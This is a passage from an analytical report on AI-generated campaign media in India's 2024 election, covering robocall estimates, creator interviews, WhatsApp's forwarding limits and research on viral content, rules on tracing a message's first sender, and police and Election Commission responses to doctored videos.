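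iToConnect said it made 25 million calls in two weeks before the election in Telangana and Andhra Pradesh. Those states voted on 13 May, so the calls may fall outside the earlier two months or overlap with them. The Indian Deepfaker expected between one million and ten million calls before 19 April.

A total of 50 million AI calls is possible, which would be one for every 19 voters and would have cost $300,000 to $1.2 million at the two most common prices. But no regulator or phone company has published records that would confirm it. People usually hang up on an automated call within two or three seconds, The Secretariat reports, so many of the calls may not have been heard. Parties probably paid for tens of millions of AI calls, but nobody outside the industry seems to know how many people listened.

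Estimates of spending are weaker still. Outlook India's article on dead politicians cited a Rest of World report that parties "may be" spending up to $50 million on AI content. By June, *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes*, an essay by Vandinika Shukla and the security researcher Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security, presented this forecast as money that parties "spent". Sagar Vishnoi, a consultant who worked on the Tiwari videos, told The Secretariat that all parties together would spend 400 million to 500 million rupees (about $5 million to $6 million), roughly a tenth of the Rest of World figure. The $60 million figure that also circulates was a consultant's estimate of a market opportunity, not of sales.

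### Interviews with the people who made the material

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of why campaigns used AI this way. It draws on 55 interviews with 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India, totalling 64 hours. The Taiwanese interviews took place around the January 2024 presidential election and covered only "defenders", such as fact-checkers, officials and journalists. In India, the team spent a week each in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai between 3 and 21 June, just after the voting, and also interviewed "creators" (political consultants, influencers, advertisers and the founders of AI firms).

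The researchers sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the portrayal helped or hurt the person shown.

| Type | Use of AI | Portrayal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft fake | Obvious | Promotional | Modi in religious iconography |
| Auth fake | Hidden | Promotional | A candidate's speech dubbed into another language |
| Deep roast | Obvious | Derogatory | Opposition leaders face-swapped into a Bollywood scene about failure |
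| Deepfake | Hidden | Derogatory | A speech altered to add controversial statements |

Defenders in both places had expected mostly the fourth type but saw little of it. Indian creators told the team that they wanted to persuade people and could do so without fooling them. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav deliberately made an image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would recognise it as AI and still absorb the message. Creators also feared prosecution and losing the reputations their livelihoods depended on. Jadoun stopped making such videos for a time after the uproar over Rashmika Mandanna, and later put a visible watermark on his work.

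The classification leaves out important cases from this campaign. An "auth fake" is authorised but not disclosed as AI-generated. Karunanidhi's videos were authorised and labelled, while the clip of Rahul Gandhi taking the prime minister's oath was flattering, unlabelled and apparently made by supporters. Regulators need to establish separately whether the subject agreed and whether the audience knew.

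Campaigns also used AI in ways that did not involve anyone's likeness. Campaign workers asked ChatGPT for dozens of differently worded captions so that a paid effort to make a hashtag trend would not look like copied text. The researchers call this AIPasta, and they use "precision propaganda" for material adapted to a narrow group, such as a video whose stock footage matches the viewers' caste and occupation. Consultants also used AI for phone surveys, speechwriting and media monitoring. Daepp and colleagues conclude that this kind of efficiency is the larger danger, because it lets a small team work in more languages and formats while being harder to detect.

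Interviews are good evidence of motives and methods, but they cannot show how common each use was. Outside researchers paid the creators $100 to $400 to discuss conduct that could lead to a criminal charge, so those who made deceptive clips had good reason to decline or keep quiet. The team interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so its finding about persuasion is based only on India.

A second survey, DGAP's *India*, a data page from the German Council on Foreign Relations, reports 62 separate AI-related cases in 1,536 news articles from 1 January to 30 June 2024. The accompanying policy paper by Dhanuraj and colleagues describes seven cases in detail. Campaigns produced five of them, including Jayalalithaa's message, Kejriwal's messages from jail and a Bengali-speaking AI newsreader.

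The 62 cases therefore include openly labelled party material as well as fakes, so the total is not a count of deceptions. It does not measure reach either, because Rathore's outreach to 1.2 million people counts as one case, and so does the newsreader, whose first video had 3,500 views in 12 hours. A fake that journalists wrote about is far more likely to be included than a phone call that nobody recorded. One of the paper's seven cases is dated July, after the period had ended. DGAP also lists a significant rise in AI-generated misinformation among its trends, although the policy paper describes its impact as relatively low.

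### Consent of the dead

Parties have long printed dead leaders on posters. Amber Sinha of the Mozilla Foundation told Al Jazeera that synthetic speech goes further than this because it attributes new opinions to the person. Karunanidhi's AI likeness, for example, praised his son's handling of the Covid-19 pandemic, which began two years after Karunanidhi died.

Relatives or a party can approve a script for a dead politician's clone, but they are often the people who gain from it. Rajasekhara Reddy was a Congress politician all his career. In 2024 his son led a rival party, while his daughter Y.S. Sharmila led Congress in the state and campaigned against her brother. A clone of Reddy endorsing his son put him on one side of a dispute between his children, which he did not live to see. Jayalalithaa's party had likewise fought over its leadership after her death.

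Indian law gave little guidance. Devika Malik, a technology policy consultant, told Al Jazeera that the dead have no established rights over their voice or likeness, although the law does protect them from defamation. That protection does not cover flattering portrayals. The IT Rules let the person impersonated, or someone acting for them, demand removal within 24 hours, but do not specify who can act for a dead politician when the heirs disagree.

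### Whose phone numbers

A personalised call also depends on personal data. The BJP's Saral app, which party workers use to enrol supporters door to door, collects a person's phone number, address, age, religion, caste, voter identity number, occupation and education, according to Dhanuraj and colleagues. The party organises this data by polling booth, a unit of 700 to 800 people. People who signed up for a party app may have expected political messages, but it is much less clear that they expected their details to be used in calls made with a synthetic voice.

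Rathore's videos reminded individual voters of government benefits they had received, which raises the harder question of how a campaign knows who received what. Unless the voters volunteered it, that information belongs to the state. In March 2024 the Election Commission acted on a related complaint and told the central government to stop sending citizens bulk WhatsApp messages about its achievements, as The Pioneer reported in *EC directs Centre to stop sending bulk WhatsApp messages*. Those messages used no AI. Parliament had passed a data protection act in 2023, but the rules needed to operate it did not arrive until 2025.

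### Has the voter been deceived?

Savara told Outlook India that people pay more attention if a local leader phones and addresses them by name. But this personal approach is also the objection to the calls, because it falsely implies that the candidate knows the voter and took the time to ring, even though the candidate may stand behind every word of the message. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), a study of public attitudes, puts robocalls that pose as the candidate in its "deception" category, along with candidates' self-promotional deepfakes.

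Listeners are unlikely to detect a voice clone on their own. In tests described in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), participants judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised AI-generated voices only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Detection is probably harder over the phone, because a phone line removes much of the detail in a voice.

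Campaigners reply that leaders have sent recorded phone messages for years, that few people thought the leader was calling personally, and that ghostwriters are accepted in politics. This argument is persuasive for a one-way message that the candidate has approved, but it fails for a two-way call, in which a language model could make a promise the candidate has never heard.

Their stronger argument is that AI widens access. A voter who does not follow Hindi can hear the Prime Minister in Odia, and a candidate without money for rallies can reach a whole constituency. Shukla and Schneier judged AI a net benefit to Indian democracy on these grounds, and Dhanuraj and colleagues call it an equaliser for small parties. The equalising effect is probably smaller than they suggest, because phone numbers are not cheap even though the software is, and the party with the largest database gains most from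 each drop in price.

None of these benefits requires hiding the use of AI. Jadoun told The Secretariat that his calls opened with a notice that they were AI, and he was betting that people would stay on the line. But he conceded to Outlook India that a spoken notice was the only safeguard available, and the publication doubted that it would mean much to rural voters who had never heard of voice cloning. Sellers describe the calls as highly effective, but none has published a comparison of labelled and unlabelled ones.

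### No rule required a label

In 2024, no binding Indian rule required parties to tell voters that a voice or video was synthetic. MeitY addressed its March advisory on labelling, which was of doubtful legal force, to technology companies rather than campaigns. The Election Commission warned parties about deepfakes in an advisory on 6 May, but did not ask them to label AI material until after the election.

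Disclosure was therefore voluntary. Rebelo reported that Jadoun and Nayagam signed an ethics manifesto with another start-up, and that Jadoun stopped taking political work after the second phase of voting because of what parties were asking for. Kejriwal's messages carried a notice, but Dhanuraj and colleagues record no AI disclaimer on Rathore's videos and calls to 1.2 million people.

The closest thing to a check was advance approval of advertisements. Years before cloned calls existed, the Commission had extended this requirement to bulk text and recorded voice messages and restricted them in the last 48 hours before polling, according to NDTV's *Bulk SMSes, Voice Messages to Be Monitored by Election Commission*. A committee could vet the script of a cloned call, but it was not instructed to ask whose voice would read it or whether the voice would be machine-generated. A two-way call has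 no fixed script to submit. In March 2026, weeks after the amended IT Rules made labels compulsory on platforms, the Commission again ordered advance approval for voice messages before five assembly elections, according to News On AIR's *EC mandates pre certification of political ads on electronic and digital media* (2026).

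## How synthetic media spread on WhatsApp

Some of the campaign's synthetic media, such as an AI-generated endorsement by the late Y.S. Rajasekhara Reddy, spread on WhatsApp, where takedown rules have less effect than on a public platform. In 2021 the government put the number of Indian WhatsApp users at 530 million (Money9, 2021), well above the usual figure of 400 million.

### How a clip passes from phone to phone

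WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so the company cannot read them in transit. It can still see patterns such as how fast a new account sends messages, and it bans accounts that behave like spammers. It sees content only when a recipient reports a chat, which sends the company the most recent messages.

An ordinary WhatsApp group can have up to 1,024 members. Administrators can also combine groups into a "community" and post to all of them at once. According to Rest of World's *Inside the BJP's WhatsApp Machine* (2024), the Mozilla Foundation warned in April 2024 that this feature could endanger elections.

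WhatsApp has restricted forwarding several times. Before July 2018 a user could forward a message to as many as 256 people at once, according to MIT Technology Review, and recipients saw no sign that it was a forward. That year mobs in India killed more than two dozen people after false rumours about child kidnappers circulated on the app. On 19 July the government warned WhatsApp that it might sue, Fortune (2018) reported, and on the same day the company announced a test that would limit forwarding to five chats in India and 20 elsewhere. According to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018), India's limit was lower because people there forwarded more messages, photos and videos than anywhere else.

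WhatsApp extended the five-chat limit worldwide in January 2019. Since April 2020, users have been able to forward a message to only one chat at a time if it is already at least five forwards from its origin. In 2022 the site WABetaInfo found a test version of the app that let users send any forwarded message to only one group at a time.

WhatsApp reported that its early limits on forwarding cut forwards worldwide by 25%, and that highly forwarded messages fell by 70% in the weeks after the 2020 change. Digital Witness Lab, a Princeton University group that studies social media platforms, notes in the Pulitzer Center's *How Digital Witness Lab Analyzed Data From BJP WhatsApp Groups* (2024) that it is unclear what those messages contained.

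The label "Forwarded many times" depends on a counter inside the encrypted message. Each forward adds one, and at five the recipient's app shows the label with a double arrow. WhatsApp cannot read the counter, and the counter does not record who made the message or who sent it first. It also counts only the forwards in a single chain, so if a party worker forwards a new video to 500 groups in small batches, the counter is one in every group, although tens of thousands of people may have received the video.

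Users can easily reset WhatsApp's forward counter by saving a video and uploading it again, or by copying and pasting a text, and Rest of World saw people do this. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and found that 59% of the duplicates of content with a forwarding label did not have the label.

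Researchers at Loughborough University interviewed 102 British users and found that they misunderstood WhatsApp's "forwarded" tags. The university's *Misinformation on Personal Messaging* (2024) confirmed the findings with a survey of 2,000 people. Indian users, who have had the tags for longer, may read them differently.

WhatsApp brought Channels, its one-way public broadcasts, to India in September 2023. Unlike private chats, they are not end-to-end encrypted, so the company can read and remove posts. WhatsApp verifies some channels, but Digital Witness Lab found no sign that it tells users when one belongs to a political party. When a user forwards a channel post to a private chat, the company cannot see the forwarded copy.

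### Copies that a takedown does not reach

A takedown on YouTube or X does not remove the copies on WhatsApp, because each recipient's phone stores its own. A sender can delete a message for everyone in a chat within about two days of sending it, and a group's administrator can delete it from the group, but neither step affects copies that members have already forwarded.

In January 2024 Kanav Sharma, an electrician in the Himalayan town of Mandi, saw a Facebook video of police dragging young men away. The captions claimed the men had attacked a Hindu procession in Mumbai after Modi opened a new temple to the god Ram in Ayodhya. Sharma shared the video in a WhatsApp group where residents look for odd jobs, and within ten minutes it was in groups with more than 1,700 members. The footage was from a 2022 protest in Hyderabad. Deleting the video from Facebook would not have removed it from those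 groups.

Old material also recirculates. On 11 January, Rest of World saw a video in an official BJP group that depicted Rahul Gandhi as Ravana, the demon king of Hindu epic. The next day it reached a fan club group for a local politician, already labelled "Forwarded many times", and a member posted it there again an hour later. It reappeared in that group on 9 February.

WhatsApp could detect such copies only through client-side scanning, in which its app would compare the files on each phone with a list of banned ones. This leaves the encryption intact but gives whoever writes the list power over private conversations, and a clip's maker can often evade it by altering the clip slightly.

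### The BJP's groups in one town

The BJP uses WhatsApp on a larger scale than any other Indian party. Rest of World and Digital Witness Lab spent five months studying the party's WhatsApp operation in Mandi, which had about 26,000 residents at the last census. Administrators affiliated with the party ran more than 400 groups there. One worker described a team of 500 volunteers that was preparing to run about 600 groups by polling day.

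Some of the party's WhatsApp groups follow its hierarchy, from the national level down to individual polling booths, and others are for farmers, doctors, traders, women or members of particular castes. Party offices in Delhi send out material every day. Volunteers collect local phone numbers and add people by hand. Rest of World watched one volunteer add more than a hundred people at a time, using three accounts to avoid WhatsApp's spam detection.

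The party's social media head in Himachal Pradesh counted about 8,000 groups in the state. The newspaper Deccan Herald put the national total at at least five million, which would be nearly five for each polling station. Unnamed party leaders told the newspaper they could get a message from Delhi to anywhere in India within 12 minutes. Outsiders cannot check these figures.

Many of these groups do not look political. One is for keeping Mandi clean, but its administrators include a BJP member. A local party leader told Rest of World that volunteers use such "third-party" groups for material they consider unsuitable for official ones, including misinformation and hate speech. In one of them, an anonymous account posted a photograph of Arvind Kejriwal at a 2016 Muslim celebration and called him a terrorist. The account's owner admitted by phone to sharing disinformation and knowing that most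 of it was untrue.

Digital Witness Lab collected 8,169 messages from 20 WhatsApp groups in Mandi between 8 January and 3 February 2024, around the opening of the Ram temple. In openly political groups, the daily average rose from 124 messages in the week before the opening to 234 during it. In groups that party workers ran without saying so, it rose from 129 to 255. In independent community groups it rose only from 62 to 72, which suggests that the party organised most of the surge. The sample is small, and the reporter found no comparable groups from other parties.

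The lab did not count AI-made items, but its work helps explain why AI mattered less than people expected. Shivam Shankar Singh, a consultant who used to work with the BJP, told Rest of World that distribution was more important than narrative. A party with this network can spread an old photograph with a false caption as easily as a cloned voice.

### What people's phones contained

Researchers cannot sample WhatsApp from outside, so they depend on users to donate data. Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University and Simon Chauchard of Carlos III University in Madrid built a tool that lets users choose which groups to share. It leaves out very small groups, removes names and phone numbers, and blurs faces. Researchers usually examine only the messages labelled "Forwarded many times", because these have already reached many people.

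*Generative AI and Political Discourse* reports a pilot that Garimella ran between August and October 2023, using WhatsApp data donated by a convenience sample of about 400 people from three villages. Their phones held more than a million items from over 1,000 groups, and just over 2,000 of those items were viral. Garimella checked the viral text, images, audio and video by hand and found fewer than a dozen items made with AI, or under 0.6%. None was text, though he acknowledged that AI text is hard to recognise.

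Several of the AI-generated images and videos were deceptive. People passed off AI images as photographs of a new railway station in Ayodhya, and an AI image of Modi as a natural phenomenon in Fiji. In one lip-synced video, a muscular Hindu monk made hateful remarks about Muslims. Others were erotic or inspirational clips, or memes that nobody would mistake for photographs.

*How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (Garimella and Chauchard, *Nature*, 2024) drew on about two million messages donated by WhatsApp users. Fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 viral messages, or about 1%, were AI-made. If the count was between 19 and 23, chance alone would put the true share between roughly 0.6% and 1.9%. The real uncertainty is wider, because donors from the same places share groups and receive the same messages, and they do not represent India as a whole.

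The count has larger gaps than the interval suggests. It excluded text and audio, so it could not include voice clones sent as recordings, and a cloned voice over genuine footage could easily pass for an ordinary video. Voice clones made up nine of the 12 AI items in BOOM's tally of the campaign. The article came out two days after the vote count, too early to cover the last weeks of campaigning in any depth. A method that starts from viral messages also misses personalised ones, such as Shakti Singh Rathore's videos in Ajmer, because few people had a reason to forward a greeting addressed to them by name.

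The largest study, Nemani and Garimella's *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, covers the election itself and was presented at a 2026 conference on web and social media. It used data donated by 3,127 people at 100 locations in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. The researchers collected more than 5.5 million messages from 4,818 groups between April and September 2024. WhatsApp had labelled 55,936 of the messages, about 1%, as forwarded many times. About 10% of the groups were explicitly political, but politics was the second most common subject after commerce. About 10% of political videos were viral, compared with 1% of political texts.

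This study does not update the 1% estimate, because its annotators had no label for AI-made items. They labelled messages as misleading, hateful, casteist, political and so on. The "misleading" label covered cheapfakes and genuine footage in a false context, whatever tools the maker had used.

Nemani and Garimella also tested whether AI models could do the labelling. Forty local annotators had classified 16,379 messages, and the researchers compared the models' labels with theirs. On the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly with the share of true cases found, models scored 0.67 for political content but only 0.26 for misleading claims. Correcting for the rarity of misleading messages raised the second score to 0.54, which is still too low for automatic moderation. The annotators also often disagreed with one another, so part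 of the difficulty lies in the categories.

WhatsApp messages about subjects covered on prime-time television news appear to have been only moderately more likely to be viral than other messages. The researchers matched 2,884 messages to subjects from five prime-time news shows and found that on average 28% of the messages on each subject were viral, against 1% of all messages. But their working sample contained every viral message and only about one in 20 of the rest, so about 20% of it was viral. The matched messages appear to have come from that sample, in which case the 28% should be compared with 20% rather than 1%. The second most common subject was Swati Maliwal, whose cloned voice appeared in the fake phone call that circulated in Delhi. The study does not show whether any of the matched messages contained the clone.

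Ordinary misinformation was much more common than AI content. Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (*Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, 2025) collected 604 viral messages from 31 Hindu men in a Jharkhand village in mid-2023, and a local fact-checker classed more than 25% as misinformation. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, 2025) found 401 cases of misinformation among about 2,000 viral items in Uttar Pradesh, or 20%. Combined with the 1% estimate, these figures suggest that AI accounted for at most 4% to 5% of false viral messages, and probably less, since some AI items were harmless. That is close to AI's share of the fact-checks by Logically Facts (3.6%) and BOOM (4.7%).

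The agreement among these five studies is reassuring, but they are not independent, because Garimella worked on all of them. Nearly all the donors lived in the Hindi-speaking north, and the estimates come from different months. Nobody has published a comparable count for Tamil Nadu or Andhra Pradesh, where parties used AI likenesses heavily.

Even if only a small share of viral messages are AI-made, they can reach many people. Nemani and Garimella's donors had about 18 viral messages each, so if 1% were AI-made, there would have been one for every five or six donors.

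### How far a clip can travel in three hours

Liu and colleagues also estimated how far messages travel. They could see when a message arrived in each of the 5,953 groups in their sample, but not where it came from. They inferred the likely route from the timing, then used a tree model to account for groups they could not see. They estimated that, on average, a piece of misinformation passed from each group to 3.7 others for nearly five steps, compared with 2.9 others for 4.5 steps for an ordinary message.

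Those averages add up to about 770 groups for a misinformation message and 170 for an ordinary one. The ratio fits the researchers' estimate that harmful messages reach about five times as many people. The totals are much less certain, because they depend on the assumption that the sample contained 2% of all groups. The researchers also tested rates of 1% and 5%, which would put the misinformation total at about 1,600 and 300 groups respectively.

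The researchers did not estimate speed, so this calculation is only an illustration. Suppose someone posts a clip at 9 a.m. in five groups of 104 members each, the median in Liu and colleagues' data. Until noon, a few members of every group that receives the clip each forward it to one new group within half an hour. Suppose also that half of the memberships in these groups belong to people who have already received the clip elsewhere.

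| Members of each group who forward it | Groups reached by noon | Places in those groups | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 3,640 | About 1,800 |
| 2 | 635 | 66,040 | About 33,000 |
| 3 | 5,465 | 568,360 | About 284,000 |

The figure of one half is a guess, but the overlap between groups must be large, because 400 groups of this size in Mandi would have 41,600 places, far more than the town has residents. Many members would also not open the clip. The result depends mostly on how many people in each group forward the clip, which varies with the content. A dull clip spreads as in the first row, while one that frightens or angers people may spread faster than in the third.

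Since February 2026, platforms in India have had three hours to obey an official takedown order. In the middle row, a clip would be in 635 groups by that deadline even if the order had arrived when the clip was first posted. WhatsApp's limits would not have blocked any of these forwards, because each person sends the clip to only one group. The limits work by discouraging people from sending it to a second or third group.

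### The rule on tracing the first sender

Police might be able to find the person who started a message even if nobody can remove the copies. Rule 4(2) of the IT Rules 2021 requires significant social media intermediaries whose main service is messaging to be able to identify a message's "first originator" when ordered by a court or an authority with powers under section 69 of the IT Act, according to the law firm Bhatt & Joshi Associates. The order must concern a serious matter, such as state security, public order or sexual violence. Officials may use the power only when less intrusive means will not work, and the company does not have to disclose the message itself. If the originator is abroad, the first person to send the message within India is treated as the originator.

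WhatsApp could comply in two broad ways. It could store a digital fingerprint of every message with the sender's identity, then look up the fingerprint of any clip the police supply. Or its app could attach the first sender's identity to each message in encrypted form and keep it there each time the message is forwarded, with someone holding the key. Both designs need a record for every message, because nobody knows in advance which messages a court will ask about.

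Tracing would catch a careless person who makes a deepfake and sends it from their own phone, but it would be much less useful against a cautious one. Trimming a clip changes its exact fingerprint, and a video that is saved and re-uploaded appears to start with the person who uploaded it. Many viral clips also come from other platforms. If the police had traced the Mandi video along the chain that Sharma began, they would have reached Sharma, an electrician who believed it was genuine.

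WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in May 2021, and the court issued notice to the government that August (Lagatar News, *Delhi High Court issues notice in WhatsApp, Facebook challenge*, 2021). The company argues that tracing would force it to break end-to-end encryption, that the rule violates users' rights to privacy and free speech, and that MeitY had no power under the IT Act to make it. It has also asked the court to rule out criminal liability for noncompliance, according to Supreme Today (2024). The government mainly argues that without tracing, the police cannot find the people behind false messages, including messages that provoke communal violence.

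On 22 March 2024 the Supreme Court sent a batch of related petitions to the Delhi High Court, which heard them on 25 April, the day before the second phase of voting. WhatsApp's lawyer, Tejas Karia, told the judges that the company would leave India if it had to break encryption, according to Outlook Business' *Will WhatsApp Shut Down In India?*. When the judges asked whether any other country had considered the issue, the company's side answered that no such rule existed anywhere, "not even in Brazil", according to Udayavani's *Delhi HC adjourns hearing on Facebook, WhatsApp pleas challenging IT rules* (2024). The judges adjourned the case to 14 August 2024, and no judgment on the rule appears to have followed.

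WhatsApp's threat to leave was partly a bargaining position, since India is its largest market, but its technical objection is sound. Encryption protects the identity of a message's first sender as well as its contents. A journalist's source or a party dissident who forwards a document needs that protection, and the rule would remove it from every user in order to identify a few. Tracing would also do little about election deepfakes, because most of the likely charges are too minor to justify an order and a clip can do its damage before an order arrives.

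### Measures that leave encryption alone

Forwarding limits apply equally to all messages, so nobody has to decide which ones are false. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and Garimella (2019) simulated these limits using an epidemiological model and data from groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They concluded that limits can delay a message considerably but cannot stop highly viral content from spreading through public groups.

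Delaying a rumour matters more in an election than that conclusion suggests, because one that arrives after polling day can no longer change a vote. Small cuts in forwarding also compound. If the average number of forwarders per group in the middle row of the table fell by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5, the clip would reach about 160 groups by noon instead of 635. But a party volunteer with enough time can still post a clip by hand to each group on a list.

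A label embedded in a video file could work alongside encryption, because the recipient's app can read it after decrypting the file. But compression can strip the label, and the 2026 duty to embed such labels does not apply to people who run free software at home. Labels are therefore more useful for parties' authorised likenesses than for anonymous fakes, because the makers of authorised likenesses have less reason to hide their use of AI.

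Users who doubt a message can forward it to a fact-checker's WhatsApp tipline and get an assessment back, so content leaves the encrypted chat only when a member chooses to share it. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) reviews research that found much content reaches tiplines before it appears in collections from large public groups. This makes tiplines useful for early warning as well as for answering individual users.

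The Misinformation Combat Alliance, an association of Indian fact-checkers and other organisations, opened the Deepfakes Analysis Unit's tipline in March 2024, a few weeks before voting began. According to the World Economic Forum (2024), the unit judged whether AI had made or altered a file, and 12 partner media organisations working in several languages checked whether the file's claims were true. Users received both results. The unit saw many cheapfakes as well as synthetic soundtracks, and its head told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that most of the submissions involved simple methods.

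These submissions don't reliably show how common AI-generated media was, because people send in what they already suspect. A clumsy lip-sync is more likely to reach the unit than a convincing clone. The unit's reports also led to the ElevenLabs bans, which required no access to anyone's messages.

A tipline also replies only to the person who asked. To correct a false clip in a family or village group, that person has to post the answer there and contradict a relative or neighbour. In the Jharkhand study, almost nobody in the groups challenged a false message.

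## How the Election Commission, police and platforms responded during voting

Digital rights groups asked for rules on AI in the campaign weeks before voting began. After a panel discussion on 7 March 2024, the Software Freedom Law Center, India, the Internet Freedom Foundation and a couple of dozen individuals wrote to the Election Commission and to Google, Meta, Snap and OpenAI. According to SFLC.in's *Joint Letters to ECI and Platform Companies on Generative AI* (2024), they wanted the Commission to make platforms assess the risks to the election, set up election task forces and adopt "reasonable, proportionate, and effective" safeguards, including labels on AI-made media. The quoted phrase also appears in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets regulators fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but the Commission had no comparable power.

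The Election Commission could order platforms to remove particular posts. On 2 and 3 April it told X to take down four, by politicians from the YSR Congress Party, the Telugu Desam Party, the AAP and the BJP, for breaching the Model Code. The posts were still up on 10 April, when the Commission wrote again, warning X that leaving them up would violate the platforms' voluntary code of ethics, according to NDTV's *Poll Body Orders X To Take Down Select Posts*. The Hindu reported that X then hid the posts in India but left them visible abroad, and published the Commission's letter while saying it disagreed with the order.

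### Arrests over two edited videos

The police moved much faster over the doctored speech of Home Minister Amit Shah. Congress's Telangana branch had shared the video by Saturday 27 April, eight days after voting began. On Sunday 28 April the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre complained to the Delhi police, who opened a case the same day. The centre is a unit of Shah's ministry, which also oversees the Delhi police. The charges included provoking a riot, promoting enmity between groups, forgery and publishing a false statement to affect an election, according to a PTI report in The Week (2024). *Delhi Police call Telangana CM Revanth Reddy over Amit Shah's fake video* (Singh, 2024) reported that police also cited section 66C of the IT Act, which punishes misuse of another person's password, electronic signature or "unique identification feature", and asked X and Facebook who had uploaded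 the video.

On 29 April officers from Delhi delivered notices in Hyderabad to Revanth Reddy, the Congress chief minister of Telangana, and four party colleagues. They were to appear on 1 May with the phones and computers they had used to post the video. Police in Assam arrested Reetom Singh, a "war room coordinator" for the state's Congress party, and police in Jaipur opened another case after a complaint from the BJP's social media department. By 1 May, 12 days before Jharkhand started voting, X had withheld the account of Congress's branch in the state, according to an entry in the OECD log.

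The four colleagues did not appear on 1 May, and police planned to summon them again, News Arena India (2024) reported. A Telangana High Court judge then barred coercive steps against six Congress workers accused of sharing the clip, according to the legal news service SCC Online. Another judge there rejected the Delhi police's request to overturn that protection, according to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana HC rejects Delhi police's plea in Amit Shah video case*.

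Delhi police made their first arrest on 3 May, five days after opening the case. They detained Arun Reddy, a national social media coordinator for Congress, and added a charge of criminal conspiracy. Officials accused him of being among those who had uploaded the fake video, according to The Siasat Daily's *Amit Shah fake video case*. But the magistrate who granted him bail after ten days in custody said the main allegation was that he administered the WhatsApp group where the video first appeared, and that nobody alleged he had posted or circulated it himself, ThePrint reported.

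Police arrested him again on the night of 18 June, 17 days after the last polling day, when he came to the station about another investigation. This arrest was over posts about Modi from 2022 and 2023. A judge ruled it illegal the next day because police had not served proper notice, and refused them three more days to question him, according to Bar and Bench's *PM Modi fake video case*.

According to a Reuters report in The Irish Times, *Fake videos of Modi aides trigger political showdown in India election* (2024), police had arrested at least nine people over the Shah video by 5 May in Assam, Gujarat, Telangana and Delhi, including six members of Congress social media teams. Reuters said those arrested had circulated the video, but did not say who had edited it.

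In a second case, police in Uttar Pradesh arrested Shyam Gupta on 2 May for a video he had shared on X the day before, even though his post had just over 3,000 views and 11 likes. The video appeared to show Yogi Adityanath, the state's BJP chief minister, criticising Modi for neglecting the families of people killed in a 2019 militant attack. Police called it an AI-generated deepfake, but fact-checkers found that someone had assembled it from parts of a genuine clip. Gupta went into custody for 14 days on charges that can carry up to seven years in prison.

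Police found Gupta through his internet address. Prashant Kumar, the police chief of Uttar Pradesh, told Reuters that a "tech savvy" person would have been harder to arrest so quickly, and that more than 500 people in the state were monitoring online content.

### Was enforcement uneven?

Revanth Reddy told a rally that Modi was "now using Delhi Police to win elections". Supriya Shrinate, who ran Congress's social media, accused the BJP of spreading doctored videos of its own and threatened criminal cases in states it did not govern. Reddy's charge had an obvious basis. The victim was the home minister, Amit Shah, the complaint came from a unit of his ministry, and the investigators reported to the same ministry. Shah wrote on X that "directions have been issued to the police".

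The official justification was public order. The ministry's unit complained that the clip was meant to create disharmony between communities. At a rally in Maharashtra on 29 April, Modi urged people to report fake videos to the police instead of forwarding them, saying that the law was strict and he did not want innocent people to get into trouble. The clip was also plainly false, it concerned a central campaign issue, and official party accounts had posted it, so an investigation was reasonable.

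Arun Reddy's arrest was the Delhi police's first in the case, so another force must have made the arrests in Telangana. That was presumably the state's own police, who answered to a Congress government. If so, the arrests there cannot have been simply a BJP operation.

Other evidence supports Congress. Reuters counted ten arrests over the Shah and Adityanath clips, both of which hurt BJP leaders. Clips of Rahul Gandhi, Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh also led to criminal complaints, according to a PTI report in The Arunachal Times, but Reuters mentioned no arrests over them. However, the target's party does not fully explain who got a quick response. The two actors' cloned voices criticised Modi and the BJP, but police were still investigating those clips in early May, so the actors apparently did not get the quick response that Shah and Adityanath got as serving BJP office-holders. A proper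 test would need the number of complaints and arrests, by party, from every state's police.

The Election Commission looks more even-handed than the police. Its April orders to X covered politicians from four parties, including the BJP. On 5 May Congress's Karnataka branch complained about an animated BJP video in which Rahul Gandhi and the state's chief minister feed "funds" to a large bird labelled "Muslim" and neglect three smaller birds representing the groups entitled to caste quotas. The BJP deleted the video after the Commission issued an order, according to JURIST's *India ruling party deletes X post targeting Muslims after Election Commission order* (2024). No rule on deepfakes would have covered the video, because nobody would mistake a cartoon for real footage.

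### The High Court petition

On 29 April Ashwini Vaishnaw led a BJP delegation to the Commission, where he complained about the Shah clip, which he called a deepfake. His party asked the Commission to direct X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube to find and remove election deepfakes more quickly. The request was odd because Vaishnaw, as the minister in charge of MeitY, already had more power over those platforms than the Commission did.

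Two days later the lawyers' association Lawyer's Voice petitioned the Delhi High Court. It asked the court to make the Commission write guidelines on deepfakes, and to make platforms block deepfakes of candidates and public figures until the results came out. The Tribune (2024) reported its argument that platforms took 24 to 48 hours to respond, by which time the damage was done. Its counsel, Jayant Mehta, asked for action within 24 hours, and for the Commission to vet parties' videos as it vetted their print and broadcast material. The Walkers' *Delhi High Court Directs Election Commission to Address Deepfake Video Concerns* (2024) reports that he also said people keep re-uploading deleted videos.

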